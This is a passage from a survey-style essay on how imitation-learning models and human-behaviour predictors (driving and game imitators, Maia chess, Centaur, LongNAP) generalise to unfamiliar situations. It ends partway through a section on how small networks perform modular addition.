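Other researchers have looked for evidence of people's reasons by recording more than their actions. *GABRIL* (2025) uses a record of where people looked to discourage an imitator from relying on the wrong parts of the image. Gaze is only partial evidence, since people can look at things without acting on them, but it provides information that a record of actions alone lacks.

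### Whether more data helps

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes the causal explanation and attributes these failures to limited data. In the braking example, the record contains the decisive frame, in which the pedestrian is there and the light is still off. There is only one such frame per stop, so a network trained on a few stops can get it wrong with little effect on its overall accuracy. With enough stops, a network that keeps improving its predictions should learn to brake in that frame.

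This argument requires the record to include cases where the cue and the cause separate. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a robot controller whose training data had no such cases. The network could reproduce part of the required output exactly by copying its input, so this shortcut solved the training problem perfectly and "no amount of data removes" it. The paper lists problems in other systems that resemble the brake-light problem. Some driving imitators that know the car's speed learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and some robot controllers tie their actions to the camera's position and ignore the instruction. Researchers have found a separate fix for each problem, but none has shown that a fix for one works on another. The only general remedy the paper mentions is to keep asking the demonstrator what to do, which is expensive.

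The most direct test of scale is *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026). They began with a toy version of the brake problem. A network sees whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake light is on from the previous step, and three random numbers. They scored each network by

c = log p(brake | obstacle, light off) − log p(brake | no obstacle, light on).

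A network that brakes with a probability of 0.9 in the first case and 0.009 in the second scores log 100, or about 4.6. A perfect network scores infinity. A network with no hidden layers could represent the right rule, but training never moved it toward that rule. Networks with hidden layers learned roughly the right rule, and those with more layers learned it faster.

Yue and colleagues then trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on data drawn from about 7,000 hours of recordings of people playing 3D video games. The models' inputs are the screen and their own past key presses, so they could just keep repeating the last key. To measure how much a model relies on the screen, the researchers replaced some frames with frames from other scenes in the same game, left the key presses unchanged, and calculated the KL divergence between the predictions before and after. The divergence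 generally rose with model size and the amount of data, except with the smallest dataset, 30 million frames.

This is good evidence that scale reduces one kind of causal confusion, in which the model copies its own actions. It is much weaker evidence about the brake light, because the brake light is part of the picture. A model that relied only on the light could still score well, since its predictions would change whenever a frame from another scene showed the light in a different state. The score also kept rising after some models had begun to overfit and their predictions of new recordings had stopped improving. Yue and colleagues conclude that relying on the screen and generalising well do not always go together.

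Prediction improved steadily as the data grew. For the largest model, the part of the prediction error that more data can reduce is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.23. Doubling the number of recordings removes about 15 percent of this error, and halving the error takes about 19 times as many recordings. But this relationship describes error on new recordings of the same kind of play, so it can't be used to predict how the model would act in a situation that none of the players met.

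Human raters compared videos of the models for how much each resembled a human player and how well it progressed, and they preferred the largest model. The raters had co-written the paper, although they didn't know which model they were watching, and they saw only the best of three attempts from each starting point. Yue and colleagues also noticed that models given their past key presses look more human than models given only the screen, because they hold a key down for a while before switching, even though the same information can lead a model to copy its own earlier actions.

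One failure occurred in a maze in the game Quake, where a player has to press three red buttons on the wall to open a door. Without instructions, the model never pressed all three. Pressing a button takes a few frames out of thousands, so a model that walks past the buttons and never opens the door has almost the same prediction error as one that presses them. The model got through much more often when the researchers gave it the written instruction "press the red button".

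### Detours in Manhattan

Demonstrators who always do well can leave an imitator with another gap, because their record contains few situations that follow from a bad decision. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to give turn-by-turn directions in Manhattan between the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides. The networks imitate route-finding programs rather than people, because a computer generated the routes used for training. These routes were shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the length of each street, or random walks.

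The networks produced valid routes for 96 to 99 percent of new pairs of starting points and destinations. The experimenters then introduced detours. At each turn, they had a fixed chance of replacing the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination. They ran a similar test on two networks that play the board game Othello, one trained on championship games between people and the other on synthetic games. The table shows the percentage of routes or games that remained valid at each detour rate.

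| What the network learned from | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Random walks in Manhattan | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 |
| Championship Othello games | 100 | 66 | 5 | 1 |
| Synthetic Othello games | 100 | 99 | 97 | 99 |

A few detours made most trips invalid. The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 turns, so at a detour rate of 1 percent, roughly two thirds of trips have no detour. At this rate, 66 percent of trips were valid when the experimenters forced the legal turn that the network ranked lowest, instead of a random one. Most trips with even one such detour therefore seem to have ended in a turn that doesn't exist.

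The random-walk network also had about 31 times as many routes to learn from as the shortest-path network and was about 17 times larger. These advantages can't be the whole explanation. The network trained on shortest paths with altered street lengths was as large as the random-walk network and had 31 million routes to learn from, but only 52 percent of its trips were valid at a detour rate of 1 percent.

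Of these navigation and Othello networks, only the one trained on championship Othello games learned from people's choices, and it was one of the fragile ones. Strong players rarely make the moves that a random detour forces, so their games contain few of the positions that follow. Random play reaches many kinds of positions and teaches the rules thoroughly, but a record of random moves doesn't show what a person would do after a bad one. The test also measures only whether moves are legal, so a network could pass it by choosing a legal turn at a closed street that a particular taxi driver would not take.

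Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk network's routes and found streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that the network was far from having learned the true map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same network and found an accurate map. The network tends to lose track of its position late in a trip when the destination is still far away. Such situations made up 0.1 percent of those in training and 5.4 percent of those in a test with longer trips. When the researchers forced the worst legal detour on three quarters of its moves, the network completed 63 percent of trips. Strengthening its internal signal for the correct position raised that to 72 percent.

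A network can make an impossible turn because its map is wrong or because it has lost its place on a correct map, and the detour test can't distinguish between the two. The networks trained on shortest routes do seem to lack an accurate map. Beckmann and colleagues also found that a narrower network trained on random walks, with as many layers as the large one, completed 78 percent of trips with detours, so the large network's extra size had not made it more robust.

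### Chess players and impossible boards

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) used a huge record of human chess games to build Maia, a family of networks that predict which move a player of a given rating will make. Maia is meant to match human moves rather than to win. In its worst result, a version trained on players rated 1900 predicted 46 percent of the moves of much weaker players, rated 1100, correctly. That equalled the best result that the chess engines Stockfish and Leela achieved for players of any rating.

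Each version of Maia is most accurate for players at one skill level and less accurate for players above or below it. This is a mild shift, from one group of people to another. The researchers also found that searching through possible future moves, which makes a chess engine much stronger, tends to make Maia's predictions of people worse. A successor, *Maia-2* (2024), covers all skill levels with a single model trained on 169 million games. Its tests, like Maia's, use people's ordinary online games.

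In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) put Maia into less ordinary positions by pairing it with a version of Leela, an engine that learned entirely by playing itself and is known for its alien style. Whenever the two disagreed about the best move, a third program chose between their suggestions, so Maia often had to continue from positions that Leela's moves had shaped. With a win counted as 1 and a draw as a half, Maia alone averaged 0.40 points a game against Stockfish and Leela alone averaged 0.35. The team averaged 0.54 when the third program had learned from the results of games. Maia's suggestions were evidently still useful in those positions, but the team's score can't show whether a person would have chosen them.

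*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) uses much stranger boards. The demonstrator was the chess engine Stockfish, so the experimenters could find out what it would do on any board. They trained a network on about 525 million positions labelled with Stockfish's choice of move, after removing every position that can arise only when a pawn becomes another piece. They then tested the network on positions of that kind, on shuffled starting positions, and on invented boards with up to fifteen white knights.

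On ordinary test positions, all of the network's moves were legal and 56 percent matched the first choice of a newer version of Stockfish. On boards with extra pieces, 97 percent were legal and 30 percent matched. On the boards full of knights, 90 percent were legal, but only 2 percent matched and 14 percent were among Stockfish's ten best moves. If such a board has 80 legal moves, a random legal move would be in the top ten about 12 percent of the time.

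The low match rate overstates the decline, because a side with fifteen knights has many good moves and the one Stockfish ranks first may be only slightly better than the rest. Even so, the network's ability to play legal moves carried over to unfamiliar boards much better than its ability to choose moves as Stockfish would. Measuring only the share of legal moves, which was 90 percent, would not have revealed this difference.

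Something similar may happen with human habits in rare situations. In the card game Hanabi, players hold cards that only their partners can see and give each other a limited number of hints. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) measured how much meaning players read into these hints beyond their literal content, by taking how often a play should fail if the player uses only what the rules guarantee and subtracting how often it actually failed.

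The difference was 26 percentage points for experienced human players and 22 for the most convention-dependent of a series of agents that had not learned from human games. Most of the human advantage came from the unusual habit of using a colour hint about one card to convey something about another. On plays that followed such a hint, the difference was 61 points for people and 14 for the agent. These plays made up less than 3 percent of all human plays.

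The agent scored 24.2 on average against the human players' 18.5, but it did not use hints as they do. Fukushima and Puphal note that researchers increasingly use imitators of human players as stand-ins for people, because tests with people are expensive. But an imitator's training data would contain few examples of the human way of using hints. The imitator could match people on most turns and still miss the habits that most distinguish them from other competent players.

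### Imitators trained on millions of hours

These imitators each learned a fairly narrow activity, but developers have since tried to cover almost everything people do at a computer. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes FDM-1, which predicts key presses and mouse movements from video of the screen. Screen recordings rarely include a record of the keys pressed, so the developers first trained a labelling model on 40,000 hours of recordings from paid contractors. If a K appears on the screen, the person probably pressed K. The labelling model can also use later frames, so it can recognise a copy command when the text is pasted elsewhere. The developers used it to label 11 million hours of video, and trained FDM-1 on part of that video.

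They then trained the desktop model on less than an hour of driving data, and it steered a real car around a block in San Francisco by pressing arrow keys on a web page. At the start of this extra training, it correctly predicted the key press (left, right or none) 50 percent of the time. Guessing at random would be right a third of the time, and always choosing the most common option would do better than random guessing. A version that hadn't been trained on screen recordings did significantly worse and improved more slowly.

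Training on computer use evidently helps a model learn to steer. Key prediction measures how closely FDM-1 resembles a human driver, but the test used the kind of driving the model was about to learn from. The trip around the block measures success at driving rather than resemblance to a person. Neither test compares how FDM-1 and a person respond to something on the road that was absent from the driving data.

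A situation can also be new to an imitator but familiar to people. Standard Intelligence worked hard to remove delays between its model and the computers it controls, because the model "has never seen lag before", and cut the time from screen capture to action to 11 milliseconds. People often use slow computers, and usually wait to see whether a click has worked before clicking again. In Yue and colleagues' game-playing experiments, the view sometimes shook when the model received written instructions, mainly because processing the text slowed its reactions.

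They also found that their training program and their playing program used different functions to shrink each picture. The results looked identical to people, but the difference contributed to a gap between the model's good predictions and its poor play. Human judgement about which situations are unusual is therefore an unreliable guide to where an imitator will have trouble.

Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, trained an imitator on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. They chose videos that include a picture of the player's controller showing which buttons are being pressed. They used the picture to label the player's actions, then covered it before training so that the model couldn't read the actions from it instead of learning to respond to the game. To test the model on an unfamiliar game, they left one game out of training, then trained the model further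 on a little data from that game and compared it with a network trained on that data alone. In a 3D action game with 30 hours of data, the imitator's success rate was 52 percent higher in relative terms for combat and 25 percent higher for navigation. It was only 5 percent higher for tasks peculiar to that game, where what the imitator had learned from other games was little help.

One decision improved the model's performance but made it somewhat less like a person. When trained on all of the video, the model was idle too often, so the researchers kept only the segments in which the player was pressing something at least half the time. This removed 45 percent of the data, including most of the pauses, but in many unfamiliar situations a person's first reaction is to stop and look.

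Other projects report that training on recordings from one setting improves performance in another. In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 259 hours of people's recordings, mostly of video games, and more than 1,000 hours of automatically labelled play. After further training on robot tasks, it succeeded at 96.6 percent of one set of object-handling tasks and 83.3 percent of a set of navigation tasks. In *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) added 39,000 tutorial videos to the training of a computer-use model and raised its success rate on a standard test from 9.3 to 15.8 percent. These figures measure how often the models completed their tasks, not whether they acted as the recorded people would have.

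### What people would do in the same place

Success in a new setting can be a sign that an imitator has stopped resembling people. Magne and colleagues note that some of their test tasks take only a few minutes to attempt, but human players can need several hours of attempts to complete them. A faithful copy of someone who has never seen the game should at first fail as beginners do, so a model that succeeds at once is competent but unlike a beginner. The success rate is also the same whether a model fails as a beginner would or in a way that no person does.

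To tell these apart, researchers need a record of what people did in the new setting, and few of the experiments have one. Such a record can be hard to get for driving because, as de Haan and colleagues point out, it may not be possible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained imitator gets into. A simulator avoids the danger, but drivers who know they can't be hurt may drive differently.

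Chess would be an easier place to start. Many people play Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, and the online server Lichess publishes its games. Researchers could train a network like Maia only on ordinary games and measure how often it predicts the moves people make from the shuffled positions. People may also be less predictable in unfamiliar positions, so a drop in accuracy would not by itself show that the network had become less human. The researchers could therefore train a second network on people's Chess960 games and test both on games that neither has seen. If the first network predicts moves much less accurately than the second, people are still predictable in these positions and the first network does not play like them, even if it wins more games than they do.

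## Predicting people in tasks the model has not seen

For decades, psychologists have invented tasks that nobody meets outside a laboratory, given each task to hundreds of people, and recorded every choice. These records show what people do in new settings, so researchers can train a model on some of the experiments and compare its predictions with what people did in others.

The best-known model of this kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They gave Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 extra training on text transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices, for example between slot machines with unknown odds. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, with the instructions followed by every trial in order. The extra training applied the −log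 π loss only to the words that record a person's choice, so Centaur becomes an imitator when it is used to make choices.

The researchers kept a tenth of the people in each experiment out of the training data. Centaur's average loss on those people's choices was 0.44, which means it typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64 percent. The loss was 0.58 (about 56 percent) for the original Llama and 0.56 (about 57 percent) for a collection of specialist models, which are formulas that psychologists devised for particular kinds of task, such as one for how a gambler revises expectations after each win or loss. Centaur beat the specialist models in all but one experiment.

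This comparison somewhat favours Centaur. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit a specialist model to each person separately, but here each specialist model used the same parameter values for everyone. Centaur can adjust to each person because it reads their earlier choices before predicting the next one.

### Magic carpets, a third machine and a law exam

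Predicting a new person in a familiar task is only a small step from the training data, so Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on changed tasks. In the two-step task, a player chooses between two spaceships and looks for treasure on the planet where the chosen ship lands. Each ship usually flies to one planet and occasionally to the other. Centaur was trained on this version, then tested on one with magic carpets instead of spaceships, which was not in its training data. For a bigger change, the researchers added a third option to a game with two slot machines. Finally, they tested Centaur on logic problems based on the Law School Admission Test. They had kept all experiments on logical reasoning out of the training data.

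The table gives the average losses. The last column is the loss of a model that gives every option the same probability.

| Task | Centaur | Llama | Specialist model | Even guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Slot machines with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Logic problems | 1.65 | 1.92 | none | 1.61 with five answers |

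The magic carpet version changes the wording of the task but not its structure. Adding a third slot machine does change the structure, but the training data included games with two options and games with more than three, so three is within the range Centaur had seen. The specialist model did little better than guessing in that game because Binz and colleagues had fitted its parameters to the two-option version. Its score shows that the formula transfers badly, but psychologists might still have predicted these players with a formula fitted to the new game.

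The logic result is harder to interpret. Centaur clearly improved on Llama, but the law exam questions have five possible answers, and assigning equal probability to each would give a slightly lower loss than Centaur's. The original study was about how well people judge their own ability, so some of the scored responses may have been estimates with many more possible values, which would raise the loss. The New York Times (2025) reported that Centaur tended to get right the questions that people got right and to fail on those that people found hard. This resembles human performance, but any model that does worse on harder questions would show some of the same pattern.

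Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on six more experiments from outside its training data, including moral dilemmas and economic games. It predicted people better than Llama did in five of them. In the sixth, which required a long series of decisions, the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. They also trained a smaller version, Minitaur, from a model with 8 billion parameters. Minitaur did well on tasks close to its training data but was less reliable on unfamiliar ones, so a model's score on familiar tasks is not a reliable measure of how well it will predict people in new ones.

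In an earlier study, people learned to predict how other people would play four simple economic games, but had trouble predicting an artificial player with matched statistics. When tested for the same weakness, Centaur predicted the human players with 64 percent accuracy and the artificial one with 35 percent. A model that was only good at finding patterns might have predicted both well.

### How predictable people are

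A loss is hard to judge without knowing how consistent people are. Suppose people pick option A 70 percent of the time, and nothing reveals in advance who will pick it. The best possible model gives A a probability of 0.7, and its average loss is

−0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3 ≈ 0.61.

No model can do better than this, and an even guess scores 0.69, so the whole range between ignorance and perfection is 0.08. A model that gives A a probability of 0.9 has the right favourite but a loss of 0.76, which is worse than guessing. In general,

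average loss = H + KL(people || model),

where H is the entropy of people's choices, a measure of how unpredictable they are given the same information. H sets a limit on every model's score, which researchers call the noise ceiling.

H is the same for any two models that predict the same choices from the same information, so it cancels when researchers subtract one model's loss from the other's. The scores therefore show that Centaur is closer to people than Llama is. They don't show how far Centaur still is from people, which an operator needs to know if they want an imitator that chooses each action with the same probability as its demonstrator.

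Binz and colleagues estimated a ceiling on how well choices could be predicted in two experiments, one about gambles and one about choosing between earlier and later payments. Centaur did substantially better than this ceiling. This is possible because the estimate treats each choice as independent, while Centaur can use a person's earlier choices to predict later ones. If half of all people always take a gamble and the other half never do, nobody can predict a stranger's first choice, but all the later ones are easy to predict. When the researchers made Centaur predict each choice without the others, it only matched the specialist models and reached roughly half of the estimated ceiling.

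The tasks may also not have been entirely new to Centaur. The studies with magic carpets, logic problems and a third slot machine appeared between 2020 and 2022, before Meta released Llama 3.1, so Llama's training data could have included articles describing how people behaved in them. Binz and colleagues looked for signs that Llama had memorised the experiments in Centaur's training data and found none, but a check for memorised transcripts can miss the influence of articles that summarise the results. Any such articles would have been in the original Llama's training data too, and it predicted people less well than Centaur, so they can't fully explain Centaur's accuracy. The extra training may still have taught Centaur to make better use of them.

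### Letting the model play

In all these tests, Centaur predicted a person's next choice from their real choices so far. As with the driving imitators, good predictions of this kind don't guarantee human-like behaviour when the model acts alone. Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one of two slot machines pays out more often until the odds reverse. If a player notices and switches once in 100 trials, a model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first, but it never switches when it plays by itself.

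They ran Centaur on such a game, with the odds reversing after 50 trials. In some runs it chose the same machine throughout, and in others it seemed to alternate at random. Llama predicted the recorded choices less accurately than Centaur, but when each model played by itself, Llama adapted to the reversal more like the recorded player. That player was a simple learning formula, not a person, so the game does not directly measure how much Centaur's play differs from people's.

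Namazova and colleagues had human data for their other two games. In one of these, the horizon task, the experimenter dictates a player's first four choices between two slot machines, and the player then has either one free choice or six. People with six choices left explore more, because they have time to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not show this effect when it played by itself, even though it predicted people's choices about as well as the specialist model.

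Binz and colleagues had reported the opposite for the same task. In their runs, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points against 52.8 for people, and it sought out the less familiar machine to a similar degree. The similar scores don't contradict the later result, since a player can earn a human-like total while exploring at the wrong times. The findings on exploration are harder to reconcile. The two studies summarised behaviour differently, and until someone applies both summaries to the same runs, Centaur's success at playing this game by itself is in doubt.

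The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test was not in Centaur's training data. Players sort cards by colour, shape or number, and have to infer the current rule from feedback and notice when it changes without warning. People generally do well, but they sometimes stick to an old rule or lose track of a correct one. Centaur made both mistakes substantially more often than people did. A specialist model was better than Centaur at predicting people's choices and at playing like them. This is only one task, but it tests the question unusually directly, because the model had to act in the same new situation that people faced.

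To match people as a group, a model must reproduce their differences as well as their average behavior. Suppose a spaceship in the two-step task makes one of its rare flights to the wrong planet and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats whatever paid off will take the same ship again, while a player who thinks about where the ships go will take the other one, because it usually flies to that planet. Some people mostly use one strategy, some mostly use the other, and some mix the two. A model that mixed them equally in every run could match the average player while playing like very few actual people. When Binz and colleagues ran Centaur many times, its runs showed the same spread of strategies as people do.

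### Taking away the instructions

A person in a new experiment learns what to do mainly from the instructions, so critics of Centaur have asked whether the model uses them. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur predicted people best and changed the transcripts in three ways. One version removed the instructions. Another also removed the descriptions of the trials, leaving only the choices. The last replaced the instructions with an order to choose the letter J every time, regardless of the rest of the text.

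With only the list of choices, Centaur still predicted people better than the specialist models on two of the four tasks. With no instructions, or with the instruction to choose J, it beat the specialist models on all four tasks and Llama on two. Every change made its predictions significantly worse than with the original transcripts, so Centaur does use information about the task, but it keeps much of its lead over the specialist models without that information.

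*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, by Xie and Zhu, traces much of that lead to patterns in the order of people's choices. They found that Centaur could beat the specialist models without a task description, but did worse than them on other tasks when the earlier choices were removed. This fits Binz and colleagues' own finding that Centaur lost its advantage when it had to predict each choice separately.

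The test with the letter J is weaker evidence than it looks. The transcript still contained the choices of a real person who had never received that order and often chose something else. Anyone who read that a player had been told to press J, then watched the player press other keys for fifty trials, would stop expecting J, so ignoring the order is the right way to predict that person. A fairer test would give the order to real people and to Centaur, let both play from the first trial, and compare their choices.

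People have habits, so a model that relies on a person's past choices can still be humanlike. But this reliance is a problem when a new situation calls for breaking a habit, because the description of the situation then matters more than anything the person did before.

Researchers have also tested whether Centaur has human limits. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025) describes experiments by Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly remember about seven. Bowers also got it to report a response time of one millisecond. The response time means little, because a text predictor can only write down a number and has no reaction time to report. The digit result is more serious, because Llama can copy long strings and training on millions of human choices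 evidently did not teach Centaur to forget as people do. As with limits on planning, a model can learn from a record of human behavior only the limits that appear in it.

*Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that even a model that behaved like a person under such manipulations might explain nothing about how people think. Binz conceded part of this when he told The New York Times that Centaur does not yet point to a new theory of the mind, though he hopes it can serve as a benchmark for theories. He also told Whalen, of the science site The Debrief, that the model "needs to be externally validated by the research community". Live Science asked Centaur's developers about the tests with altered instructions but had received no response when it published its article.

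### Language models as substitute subjects

Many researchers skip the extra training and ask a language model what a person would do, hoping to replace some human subjects in surveys and experiments. The results depend heavily on what they want the model to match.

In the 11–20 money request game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 units of money and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one unit less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on, so the request roughly shows how many steps of reasoning the player went through. Most people ask for 17, 18 or 19. Gao, Lee and colleagues found in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* that nearly all the methods they tried, across many language models, failed to reproduce the distribution of people's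 requests.

Language models have done much better at predicting averages. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. The predicted treatment effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished and so could not have been in the training text, which is some of the better evidence that contamination doesn't explain the result. But a model can predict an average effect correctly even if its simulated people differ from each other much less than real people do.

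Park and colleagues (2024) tried to match individuals' answers to a standard social survey. They interviewed about a thousand people for two hours each, gave a language model the transcripts, and had it answer the survey as each person would. The people took the survey twice, two weeks apart, and didn't always give the same answers. The model's answers matched a person's first answers 85 percent as well as the person's own second answers did. Dividing by people's own consistency is a simple way to account for the limit their inconsistency puts on prediction. The model had not answered the survey questions as an interviewee before, but they were ordinary questions about everyday life.

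*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) returned to the two-step task. Several current language models were given a description of the task, without being trained on people's choices in it. They predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. This suggests that models may be able to predict what people do in a new task from its description. It also means that Centaur's accuracy on this task is not good evidence that training on human choices made it choose the way people do.

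Brain scans don't settle whether Centaur behaves like a human in unfamiliar situations either. Binz and colleagues found that the values inside Centaur predicted the brain activity of people doing the two-step task better than the values inside Llama did. But Da Pelo and colleagues found that models with no training on the task also matched brain scans closely. They argue that a model and a brain can show similar patterns because both are responding to the same sequence of events, even if they process those events differently.

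### One person's phone

Laboratory tasks offer a few options at a time, while Cohen's household could type anything. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what particular people would do next on their phones. They used 1.9 million screenshots from 20 people over four weeks, covering about 1,800 hours of use. A separate model turned the screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions, each covering about 15 seconds.

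The predictor LongNAP reads a person's last 16 actions and writes a note about what may be going on. It uses the note to search its earlier notes about the same person, revises its guess, and predicts the next eight actions. A separate language model then compares the prediction with what the person did and gives it a score from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning trains LongNAP to raise this score. Unlike Centaur, LongNAP is therefore rewarded for guesses that are close to what happened, and does not have to give each possible action its true probability. If someone opens their email two-thirds of the time and a game the rest of the time, always guessing email may score best, but a copy that always opened the email would not act like that person.

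The researchers trained a separate LongNAP for each person on the first two weeks and tested it on the fourth week. LongNAP scored 0.38 on average. The same underlying model scored 0.21 after ordinary imitation training, and Gemini 3.0 Flash, a much stronger general model, scored 0.27 when it could look up examples from the person's past. About 17 percent of LongNAP's predictions scored at least 0.5, which roughly means that the main actions were right even if some details were wrong. In the 10 percent of cases where its guesses agreed with each other most, 26 percent scored at least 0.5.

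Nobody knows how high these scores could go, because a phone user's next action often depends on a message that hasn't arrived yet, and nobody can repeat the same afternoon to see whether the person would act differently. The scoring is also imprecise. When the researchers compared people's descriptions of recorded computer sessions with automatic descriptions made only from screenshots of the same sessions, the average score was only about 0.60, even though both described things that had already happened. Some people are also much easier to predict than others. LongNAP scored 0.46 on one participant who used the phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys, but Gemini scored 0.42 on the same person without any training.

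Shaikh and colleagues trained one LongNAP model on ten people and tested it on five others. It scored about 0.26 on average, only 13 percent better than Gemini, whereas models trained on those five people's own records averaged 0.38. Much of what LongNAP learns is therefore specific to one person's habits. Testing it on a familiar person is also only a mild test of how it handles unfamiliar situations, because the fourth week of someone's phone use is usually a lot like the first two.

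The researchers have also released SleepWalk, an assistant that passes LongNAP's predictions to a program that carries them out on a computer. This turns the predictor into an imitator of its user. The researchers warn that a person who habitually procrastinates may not want a program that does the same. We also can't tell from the prediction scores how SleepWalk would cope with the results of its own actions, because the four-week record has no screenshots of a person finding that a program has already done something for them, such as answering an email.

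## Learned algorithms that have been taken apart

An operator who knew the procedure SleepWalk's predictor follows might not have to rely on its prediction scores. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out a network's procedure from its parameters and the values it computes along the way. So far, they have come closest to fully understanding very small networks.

### Addition on a clock face

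In modular addition, counting starts again after a fixed limit, as on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to do this with 113 numbers instead of 12, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it learned to answer nearly all the others too.

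The researchers then worked out how the trained network adds. It turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and picks the number whose angle best matches the total. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The total is 420°, a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the angle for 2.

The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle, not the angle itself, and adds with two identities from school trigonometry:

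cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between the total and that answer. In the clock example, 2 scores cos 0°, which is 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one clock, neighbours would be only about 3° apart, and the right answer would score less than 0.002 higher than the numbers next to it. The network widens this gap by using five clocks that run at different speeds. Adding 1 moves the hand about 45° on the slowest clock and about 166° on the fastest. The right answer scores 1 on every clock, or 5 in total if all the clocks count equally. The number next to it scores 0.71 on the slowest clock, −0.97 on the fastest, and about −2 in total across all five.

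Nanda and colleagues tested this account. A formula using only the five clocks accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores, across all 1.4 million combinations of two numbers and a possible answer. The predictions got much worse when they removed any one clock from the scores, but improved when they removed everything except the five clocks, which reduced the loss by 70 percent. The account therefore seems to cover nearly everything in the network that helps it add.

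Looking inside also showed that the network was building the clocks for thousands of passes while its test results on new sums were still bad. Its accuracy on these sums jumped only when the penalty on large parameters removed the answers it had memorised. This gives some support to Cohen and Hutter's expectation that training removes parts a network no longer needs. But the planner they imagine would still be needed, unlike the memorised answers, because it has to approve every answer.

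*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how training produces such circles from random starting values. We can learn little about unfamiliar situations from this example, though, because the network accepts only 113 numbers, so anyone who doubts the explanation can run all 12,769 possible sums. Nanda and colleagues also needed a lot of manual work to explain a network with one layer and one task.

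### The same answers by another route

Other networks can give the same answers with what looks like a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add the numbers 0 to 58, with totals wrapping back to 0 after 58. Some were ordinary transformers, which can vary how much they take from each part of their input through a mechanism called attention. In others, the researchers held attention constant. Both kinds reached perfect accuracy, but the networks with constant attention tended to use a procedure that the paper calls Pizza. The paper uses the name Clock for the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had described.

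A Pizza network also puts the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 and 1 + 1 both equal 2. The midpoint of 9 and 5 is halfway from the centre to 7, and the midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 1. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7, so the network can get the answer by identifying the line.

This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 11 and 5, although the answers are 2 and 4. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some are close. The network handles these pairs by using several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are not nearly opposite on another. A Pizza network got 32.8 percent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 percent with three, while the complete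 network got them all right.

The two procedures can be equally accurate but differ in how confident they are. If w is the angle for one step around the circle, a Clock network gives answer c to the sum a + b a score of

cos(w(a + b − c)),

while a Pizza network's score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. The table shows the score each procedure would assign to the right answer, 2, using a single 12-hour circle.

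| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

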